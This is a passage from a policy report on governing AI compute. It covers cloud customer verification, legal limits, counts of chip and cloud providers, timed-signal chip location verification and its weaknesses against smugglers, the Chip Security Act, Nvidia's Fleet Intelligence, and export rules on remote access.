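Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they discover them but does not require them to search, so several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. By this reasoning, a compute provider could report a suspicious training run it already knows about without becoming a government agent. But if a law made it inspect training data it would otherwise never open, it would have trouble claiming its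 own business reason for the search, and the Fourth Amendment might apply.

A customer would then have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu thinks encryption helps, because courts have protected the contents of locked containers and some have extended that protection to encrypted files. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees and compares encryption to translating a text, which the law has not traditionally protected. Courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud. Usage figures have weaker protection than encrypted content, since the customer has to share them with the provider.

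If software marks a training run as suspicious and no employee checks it, officials who open the underlying data without a warrant may be conducting a new search. Appeals courts have disagreed about this in child-abuse cases.

Lu's other argument concerns the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from having to express something against their will. Courts have treated computer code as expression, so a law that forced a provider to write decryption software might be unconstitutional. Lu thinks a law could probably require providers to report routine figures such as processing power or training time, but sees more legal risk in requiring them to give a subjective judgment of how dangerous a model is.

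Supporters of customer verification answer that they don't need to see the content. Egan and Heim designed their scheme around information that providers already collect for billing. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 letter in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, compares customer verification to the duties of banks. Heim and colleagues add that the affected customers would be a few large companies, and that privacy laws mainly protect individuals.

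These replies are convincing for a scheme that covers only the largest customers and only their identity and usage, but they leave two problems. First, if providers must report only what they already know, they have a reason to avoid learning more, so the version that is safest under the Fourth Amendment may also be the easiest to satisfy by doing nothing. Second, foreign customers may not trust an American company to keep even limited records away from American intelligence agencies. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to open at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that providers could report customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments.

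### Attempts to put it into law

The US Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers on January 29, 2024. It combined two presidential orders, Donald Trump's from January 2021, which was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, and Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. They would also have had to report the name, address, source of payment and IP addresses of any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

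The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's because it covered small customers who would never come near a training threshold, but narrower because it left out American customers. According to Heim and colleagues, it would have let the government restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but would not have explicitly required providers to stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model. Lu also criticizes it for making the reports depend on a model's capabilities without explaining how to determine them. The earlier table suggests that a provider would have had little evidence of those capabilities.

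Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed one of the proposal's two foundations. Issues in Science and Technology reported that, as of spring 2026, cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

California nearly enacted a law that would have covered American customers too. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have regulated operators of large computing clusters, although it is better known for its safety duties for developers. Before selling a customer enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, an operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September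 2024.

Without such a law, outsiders learn about cloud customers largely by accident. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services although export controls prevented it from buying them. Issues in Science and Technology says this became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

Egan and Heim's threshold would probably have missed this case, since the university would have needed tens of millions of chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. Checking every foreign customer's name, as in the 2024 proposal, could have identified the university at any scale if it rented under its own name. But Amazon would still have needed a rule requiring it to refuse. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the chip export controls to remote access, had passed the House of Representatives and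 was before the Senate in spring 2026, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

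## How many companies each checkpoint would regulate

The third premise of the cloud argument is that there are few enough compute providers for a government to supervise. Heim and colleagues support this by comparing them with banks, which already check their customers and far outnumber the providers able to host frontier AI. But the number of cloud providers ranges from four to about 900, depending on the definition.

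### The best available counts

Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) designed the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The database also includes a sixth designer, Cambricon. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100.

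In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5 percent of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei each had between 132,000 and 226,000. Akimitsu gives a single firm a higher share, 86 percent, perhaps because Google has mostly kept its chips for its own data centers, so a survey of chip sales would miss them. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, and most of its 90 percent intervals span about a factor of two.

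Chip manufacturing is also concentrated. TSMC had 69.9 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to market research reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips, including phone chips, so it doesn't measure TSMC's share of AI chips.

The firmest numbers for the cloud layer cover the biggest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta has no cloud division, so only four of the five are compute providers in the usual sense. These figures measure who owns the chips, not who uses them, and leave out chips smuggled into China.

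Lists that include smaller providers are much longer. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracked 209 providers worldwide for its *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) but rated only 84. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100 neoclouds, of which 10 to 15 operate at meaningful scale in the United States.

The largest count comes from the US Commerce Department, which estimated in its 2024 proposal for cloud customer identification (Federal Register, 2024) that 897 companies would each have to spend about 274 hours setting up an identification program. The proposal defined cloud infrastructure broadly enough to include storage, networks and small virtual servers, so many of these companies may own no AI chips. Commerce put the government's own cost at $409,200, for two officials to spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications. At its stated hourly rate of $102.30, that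 work should cost about $1.02 million, which is still small for a national program.

Developers above the legal thresholds are harder to count. Ansari points out that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, and no one could independently check that a company had disclosed every relevant run. An official list would be only as complete as the companies' declarations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Each had at least 19 times the 32,000 chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. Five is a reasonable minimum, but Epoch AI selected these companies for their prominence and didn't test them against any law. Cen and colleagues began their search with 36 large developers, which suggests that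 the total could be a few dozen.

The model-access layer has the least useful figures. Epoch AI says OpenAI serves around one billion users, but this includes users of its consumer products, and the number of API accounts is presumably much smaller. The hyperscalers also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own clouds, so a rule on model access would have to cover them as well as the developers.

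| Checkpoint | Companies with duties | Whom they would have to examine | How firm the count is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 5 or 6 main designers and one dominant manufacturer | Buyers, and later buyers if the chips are resold | Good for Nvidia, weaker for the others |
| Cloud | 4 US hyperscalers; 10 to 15 sizable US neoclouds; 209 providers worldwide; or 897 companies under the 2024 US proposal | All customers, or only those above a threshold | Good for the largest owners; longer lists depend on the definition |
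| Developer | At least 5, perhaps a few dozen | Only themselves | Weak, because it depends on self-reporting |
| Model access | Developers and the companies that host their models | API customers or individual users, up to about a billion for OpenAI | Weak |

### Two meanings of "few"

When a government says that a checkpoint involves few parties, it may mean that few companies have legal duties, which keeps its supervisory work manageable. Or it may mean that those companies have few customers to examine, which keeps costs down for everyone else. A rule can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

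Commerce's 2024 proposal did badly on both. It was meant to identify foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. Providers would therefore have had to determine whether every prospective customer and all of its beneficial owners were US persons, and take reasonable steps to confirm the identity of anyone who claimed to be one. The exemption for Americans would have applied only after these checks. The ownership test was set at 25 percent, so a single corporate customer could have had four owners to check under that test alone.

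A size threshold can reduce both the number of providers regulated and the number of customers they must check. Suppose a country has 12 compute providers: two with a million AI chips each, four with 100,000 each and six with 5,000 each. Together they have 60,000 customers. If the law requires checks only on customers who rent at least N chips at once, a provider with C chips can have at most C/N such customers, rounded down, so a provider with fewer than N chips can't have any.

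| Smallest rental that requires a check | Providers that could have such a customer | Customers to examine at one time, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 12 | 60,000 |
| 750 chips | 12 | 3,234 |
| 32,000 chips | 6 | 74 |

The two largest providers could each have 31 customers renting 32,000 chips, and the four medium-sized ones could each have three, for a total of 74. The true number would be lower because many customers rent far fewer chips. Over a year it could be higher, since four customers could use the same chips in turn for 90 days each. Providers would still have to count every customer's chips, as they already do for billing.

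If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, there are about 20 million, so at most about 600 customers worldwide could have 32,000 each. The five developers studied by Epoch AI used about 6.1 million between them, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Without a threshold in the cloud rule, regulators would therefore spend most of their effort on customers who have nothing to do with frontier training.

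The 750-chip row is based on the United States' November 2026 rule on remote access, which requires a license when data centers abroad give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance, the chips' combined processing power as measured under US export rules. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At the speed used in the earlier training-run example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is far below frontier scale.

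The threshold limits how many customers need a license, but it has much less effect on how many a data center must identify. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), US regulators expect foreign data centers to check whether any of their customers belong to one of the listed countries. A data center can't do this by checking only its largest accounts, especially because the rule also covers access through an intermediary.

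### Chips have fewer suppliers than clouds

If the only aim were to regulate as few companies as possible, chips would be the best checkpoint. Nvidia and Google accounted for about 87 percent of the computing power in Voronoi's figures, while five hyperscalers together account for 71 percent of ownership. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers a single quarter's shipments and the second covers all the chips companies have accumulated, but the difference is large.

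Regulating chips has less of an advantage when buyers are counted too. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-center revenue, so a regulator could cover about half of those sales by examining a few companies. The rest is spread across a much larger group. Nvidia's direct customer may also be a company that assembles servers and sells them to whoever will run them. Regulators would have to track chips through each of these sales, while a cloud provider deals with its customer throughout the rental.

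A rule that applied only when a chip designer sold to an outside buyer would also miss chips that a company designs for its own use. According to Epoch AI, Google was the only direct customer for its TPU chips until 2026, when it began selling them to companies such as Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own stock of TPUs is equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. But Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom for these chips, so a rule for those suppliers could still produce an outside record of how many Google received.

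### Neoclouds and government-backed data centers

The list of providers is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis tracked 124 in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025, although some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. A neocloud can start without building a hyperscaler's full range of services, and McKinsey says neoclouds charge up to 85 percent less for AI chips. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts their revenue at $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times the figure a year earlier. It also describes a long tail of newcomers that includes former cryptocurrency companies.

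Over roughly the same period, however, the five hyperscalers increased the share of AI compute they own from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. The market has become more concentrated even though the number of providers has risen, because the newcomers are mostly small. A US rule for the four hyperscalers that rent out compute and the 10 to 15 sizable neoclouds McKinsey counts would cover fewer than 20 companies but probably most of the AI compute for rent in the country.

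Small providers still matter because a customer can rent from several at once. In the example above, the six smallest had 30,000 chips between them, so a customer who rented all of their chips would still have been below the 32,000-chip threshold. Sixty such providers would have 300,000 chips, enough for nine 32,000-chip training runs. Each run would have to use at least seven providers, which is technically difficult, but none of the seven would have a customer large enough to check. Extending the duty to all 60 would close this gap, but small companies are less able to afford compliance.

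Regulators could also set a threshold based on the provider's own equipment. According to Ansari, the 2023 executive order required reports from cloud providers with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and network connections above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster would need about 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, to reach that speed, so the requirement would exempt nearly all small providers. A customer looking for an unregulated supplier could then choose one of them.

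Government-backed and national projects also add to the number of providers. Gartner (2026), a technology research company, says buyers of AI cloud services increasingly care about sovereignty, meaning that data and infrastructure stay under their own country's control. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists several clusters run by national telecom companies, including 10,000 recent Nvidia chips at Deutsche Telekom in Munich and about 1,000 at SK Telecom in South Korea. It also reports that most national supercomputing programs cannot match the size of the largest private clusters. For now, national projects add more to the number of providers than to the amount of compute. A government that sponsors a data center also has an interest in its success, which makes it a less independent supervisor.

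Providers also rent from each other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers. The neocloud then owns the machines, but only Microsoft knows who the customer is. The rule has to state which of them must check the customer, or each may assume the other has. Resale isn't rare. Commerce expected 692 companies to have to deal with foreign resellers under its 2024 proposal.

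### Developers that run their own hardware

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 show how many of the leading developers have a separate provider that could verify them:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Who supplies most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Outside cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Outside cloud companies |
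| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Its own company |

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents in the table. The other three developers used slightly more than half, mostly on machines owned by their own corporate groups. The split is approximate because Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind alone ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million, and Meta also rents some compute from outside. Even so, a rule limited to outside customers would miss most of the work of three of the five leading developers.

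The boundary between cloud providers and AI developers could shift in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Meanwhile, SpaceX has begun renting data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, which makes it a provider to two of its competitors.

If the rules also covered internal use, as Heim and colleagues propose, Google would have to report Google DeepMind's large training runs as it would an outside customer's. This is a good answer to the problem of coverage, and it would also remove an incentive for developers to buy their own chips to escape the rule. The government could later demand Google's records and punish the company for falsifying them.

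If a company trains AI on its own computers, the government would have no second party to report on the training. A cloud provider that undercounts a customer's chip-hours loses money, so its bills are a fairly reliable record even if it has no interest in AI safety. A company reporting its own training run loses no revenue by undercounting and may avoid a regulatory duty. Research on tax compliance also suggests that reports are more truthful when they come from someone else. Checking the user's identity achieves little when it is already known, and a parent company is unlikely to cut off its own AI division on the government's behalf.

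Chip suppliers could restore part of the outside evidence by reporting how many chips they delivered to each company. The government could use those records to estimate the most compute a developer might have, but for a company as large as Google that maximum is too high to be useful. If Google DeepMind could put all the compute it used in December 2025 into a single training run, at the speed assumed earlier, it would complete 10^26 FLOP in less than two days. The government would know from the delivery records that Google DeepMind could train such a model at almost any time, but it would still have to ask Google whether it had.

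## Tracking chips and verifying their location

Chip sellers usually can't tell where a chip goes after delivery. A technology fellow quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees exports, also has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export. Location verification, which means confirming where a chip is after its sale, would give the chip checkpoint some of the continuing oversight that cloud providers already have.

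### How a timed signal locates a chip

Satellite positioning works badly for this purpose. GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data center, and researchers have built a device that fakes them for about $200. Internet addresses are also easy to disguise. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a different method in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends measuring how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return, which works as follows:

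1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. Only this chip can sign a message with the key, but others can check the signature.
2. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A correct signature shows that the reply came from this chip, and because the number was new, nobody can have recorded the reply in advance.
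5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The conversion is:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fiber-optic cable and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. A regulator that expects cheating should use the higher figure, because signals can travel faster over a radio or satellite link than through cable, but never faster than light in a vacuum.

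Suppose a company has registered a chip at a data center in Singapore, and the chip replies to a landmark there in 5 milliseconds. The signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 750 km. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A 13-millisecond reply would also rule out mainland China, because it would put the chip within 1,950 km.

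The same reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, is also well inside the circle. Combining the circles from several landmarks can narrow the area, but the result is still much less precise than GPS. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates the precision at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two neighboring data centers.

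Verifying a chip's location is harder near borders. Gdansk, Poland, is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad, Russia. To rule out Kaliningrad as the chip's location, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the chip's reply in less than 0.7 milliseconds, so it would need to be very close to the chip and have a good connection to it.

Ordinary internet traffic also takes detours and waits in queues, and every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the calculated distance, whatever the cause. In an example from IAPS, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, while one to Bratislava, roughly nine times as far away, took about 349. An honest owner's chip can therefore fail the test. With the strict speed limit, this might happen in more than half of cases, though better placement of landmarks could reduce the problem.

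### What a smuggler can do about it

A smuggler can easily delay the chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, can't answer a Singapore landmark in less than about 25 milliseconds. A computer in Singapore can't answer for it without the chip's key, and forwarding the random number to Shanghai takes just as long.

Added delay helps the smuggler only if the regulator accepts slow replies. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Singapore on a bad connection or from one in Shanghai. IAPS therefore suggests a hard time limit, after which the regulator can no longer rule out a forbidden location. The owner then has to show that the chip is close enough, which a reply over the limit does not do.

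A smuggler can remove some network delay by renting a private fiber-optic line, which avoids congestion and detours. A line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk might cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A private line could mislead a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but it can't get around a limit based on the speed of light, because the signal still needs time to cover the distance.

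The more serious attacks are on the key and the landmarks. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a computer in Singapore, which would respond in place of a chip in China. Someone who took control of a landmark could falsify its clock. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. IAPS expects the method to deter companies that fear being caught, but not to stop every determined government.

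A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected, since it needs power and a network connection to respond to a location check. A chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse therefore can't be located. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists this as a limit of the method. A data center in China could also run smuggled chips on a network with no outside connection.

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may have been smuggled, but it may also be in storage or broken. A central registry of chips and their owners would at least show which chips should respond. If a Malaysian company had registered 10,000 chips and 9,000 of them responded in time, BIS would know which 1,000 to ask about.

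Asking for a chip's location is useful only if its owner can still be reached. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains that smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country through a distributor or shell company, relabel them and ship them to China, and that the shell company then disappears. A rule would therefore need to set a short deadline for a chip's first reply after delivery and require an inspection if none arrives.

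### Timed signals compared with inspections

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate in Transformer was for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower estimate must therefore be based on far fewer landmarks or much cheaper ones. Existing cloud servers may be good enough, since a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers rented from Google.

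Either amount is small compared with the value of the chips. The harder question is whether the same money would find more smuggled chips if the government spent it on inspectors. CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied this in 2026. Feldgoise summarizes their results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

One comparison covered five methods of checking where chips are: site visits, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS or timed signals. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria.

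The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions and calculated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections never detected more than timed signals did. This strongly supports using timed signals as a first check, but the result depends on the range of assumptions simulated, and Feldgoise says timed signals still have serious limitations.

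The researchers would reserve inspections for following up on suspicious results. An inspector can count chips that are switched off, which signals cannot do. Avellar similarly recommends starting with timed signals and using video or site visits when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner can stage it or use AI to fake it.

### How many chips go missing

These drawbacks are justified only if many chips reach forbidden buyers. The best-documented cases are small. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research organization in Washington, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers included the chips in much larger contracts and used companies that lacked the proper credentials. C4ADS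 also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 440 chips, or more if some were cheaper models. The universities' 56 chips would take about 140 years to complete the 32,000-chip training run in the earlier example. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips that appear by name in the available records.

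The third C4ADS case, a Singapore company called Megaspeed, is much larger but less certain. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, but that figure is the value of everything it imported, not of chips that went missing. C4ADS says its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the company is under criminal investigation in the United States for alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate with the authorities.

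Estimates of total smuggling are far higher than the documented cases. Tavenner reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for 14 training runs of the size in the earlier example, if one developer could gather them all. Indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, according to Feldgoise, and these set a minimum. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody knows.

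Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, claims to have found 32 restricted chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom. Lava couldn't determine where the chips physically were. In response, an Nvidia spokesperson called chip diversion "a drop in the bucket", at less than half of one percent in recent court cases.

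Nvidia's percentage could be too low, because court cases include only smuggling that someone detected. Even a small share of Nvidia's sales can be a large number of chips. The company says that tens of millions of its processors are in use in approved countries, and half a percent of 20 million is 100,000, enough for three of the training runs in the example.

Two rough figures suggest that smuggling matters more to China's AI developers than to Nvidia's revenue. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100 chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If each of the 450,000 smuggled chips equaled one H100, they would make up about 16 percent of that total. An Epoch AI estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*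 attributes around a third, and possibly most, of China's AI compute to smuggling.

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, Transformer reported. But by December 3, 2026, he had acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China, according to headlines in CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026).

### The Chip Security Act

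The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that lets the government check whether someone has diverted them. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The bill doesn't require timed signals. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and Infobae lists three possible ones: inspections, sworn statements by companies, and location signals from the chip. Sworn statements would rely on self-reporting, and a smuggler willing to break export law would probably sign a false statement too.

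*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 because it requires only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when the inspector is coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. It applies less to timed signals, because a landmark can contact a chip at any moment. The committee's version also gives Commerce a year to introduce the requirement, up from 180 days in the original.

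The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 demonstration supports Foster's account that the basic technique is feasible, though a test on a few chips is weak evidence that the system would work worldwide.

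In early December 2026 the bill was still not law. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense legislation that Congress almost always passes, but Congress had not yet settled that act's final text. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on November 11 that the Senate's version of the act already included the bill and that the Trump administration had not endorsed the bill. But two days later Newsroom America described the bill as only under consideration for the Senate's version.

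On December 3, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI guessed that there was as high as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). His guess was about a group of bills, so the chance for this particular bill may be lower.

### Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds

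On November 30, 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring chips. The companies would use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also said it would visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

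Fleet Intelligence uses a small program on the customer's servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. CafeF reports that the data include power use, temperature and network delay, and that a certificate built into each chip signs them. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the program as open source and unable to change anything on the machines. It works with three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but includes cryptographic proof of identity only for the last two.

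This is a problem for older chips, which smugglers also trade. The shipments C4ADS traced contained A100, H100 and AD102 chips. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so the tool can monitor it, but without cryptographic proof, according to TecnoAndroid. The A100 and AD102 are not on the tool's list of supported generations.

The requirement is also narrower than the bill. It covers foreign neoclouds but not hyperscalers or companies that run chips in their own buildings. Nvidia gave no starting date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

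Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, at most about 1 percent of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in use in approved countries. The owners of the covered chips had mostly chosen to install it. A shell company that plans to ship its chips to China has no reason to install monitoring software, so the requirement will do little against smuggling unless Nvidia refuses to supply buyers who don't comply. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free, so an honest neocloud can't easily object to the price.

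### Where a chip is and who uses it

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. If a data center in Malaysia rented 10,000 chips to a local bank in March and to a Chinese AI developer in June, the chips would respond to the landmark just as quickly in both months, but the provider's records would list a different customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection about a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

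Avellar separates three things a government may want to verify: where the chips are, who has or uses them, and what the users do with them. Timed signals can verify only location. Customer verification mainly establishes who has or uses the chips, and gives some evidence of what they do with them. But a chip exporter checks its buyer only before the sale, and Avellar says this can't serve as ongoing monitoring. A cloud provider can repeat its checks for as long as the customer rents.

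Customer verification has the opposite weakness, because it covers only chips that end up with a provider that follows the rules. The Chinese universities in the C4ADS study bought chips for themselves, so no cloud provider had a customer to check. A data center in China that runs smuggled chips might have many customers, but it wouldn't report them to the US government.

| Situation | Timed location check | Customer check by a cloud provider |
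|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips in China, connected to the internet | Shows that the chips fail the time limit | Does not apply, since no compliant provider is involved |
| Smuggled chips in China, disconnected | Shows only that they have stopped answering | Does not apply |
| Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia under its own name | Shows nothing unusual | Identifies the company |
| Chinese company rents them through a front company | Shows nothing unusual | Depends on how well the provider traces ownership |
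| Front company runs its own chips in Malaysia | Shows nothing unusual | Does not apply, since owner and user are the same |
| Chips designed and made in China | Does not apply | Applies only if the provider is covered by the rules |

Location verification therefore addresses smuggling, and customer verification addresses remote access, which Commerce began to restrict in November 2026. It is hard to say how much smuggling and remote access each contribute to China's AI development. ChinaTalk calls them the two biggest sources of uncertainty in its estimate, and argues that the US government can't know how China uses rented compute without know-your-customer checks or something similar.

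Evidence from finished models doesn't separate the two threats either. In November 2026, the researcher Will Depue claimed to have found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the published weights of six Chinese models. Developers start training from pseudorandom numbers, and the type of chip affects how these numbers are arranged, leaving a pattern that can survive training. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that the method correctly identified the chips behind 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware. But the pattern identifies only the type of chip, so the developers could have used smuggled chips in China or rented the same type in Malaysia. An investigator would need location data to detect the first and customer records to detect the second.

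Customer verification is more useful than location verification for learning who is building powerful AI, because a developer that trains a dangerous model in Texas or Singapore may be using chips that are exactly where they should be. Location data could still help in one case, when a secret group buys chips through front companies. If 40 apparently unrelated buyers had each registered 800 chips, and all 32,000 were found in the same small area, a regulator with a registry would have good reason to send an inspector. With an accuracy of 20 miles, though, the group could hide among the ordinary data centers of any large industrial area.

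Location verification also would not let the government stop a run. Under the Chip Security Act, officials could find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that, according to Infobae, would require a license to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its license before connecting. This would allow use to be refused at the chip, a power that cloud providers currently hold, but it would require chipmakers to build in the kind of remote control that Nvidia has publicly called a bad idea.

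## Export rules that reach overseas data centers and their customers

US export law has traditionally regulated exports based on the item, its destination and its recipient, but not on who later rents a chip's computing power. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule didn't specify whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power (National Law Review, 2026). Data centers in neighboring countries began renting it out, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of the most advanced chips, some of which probably went on to China.

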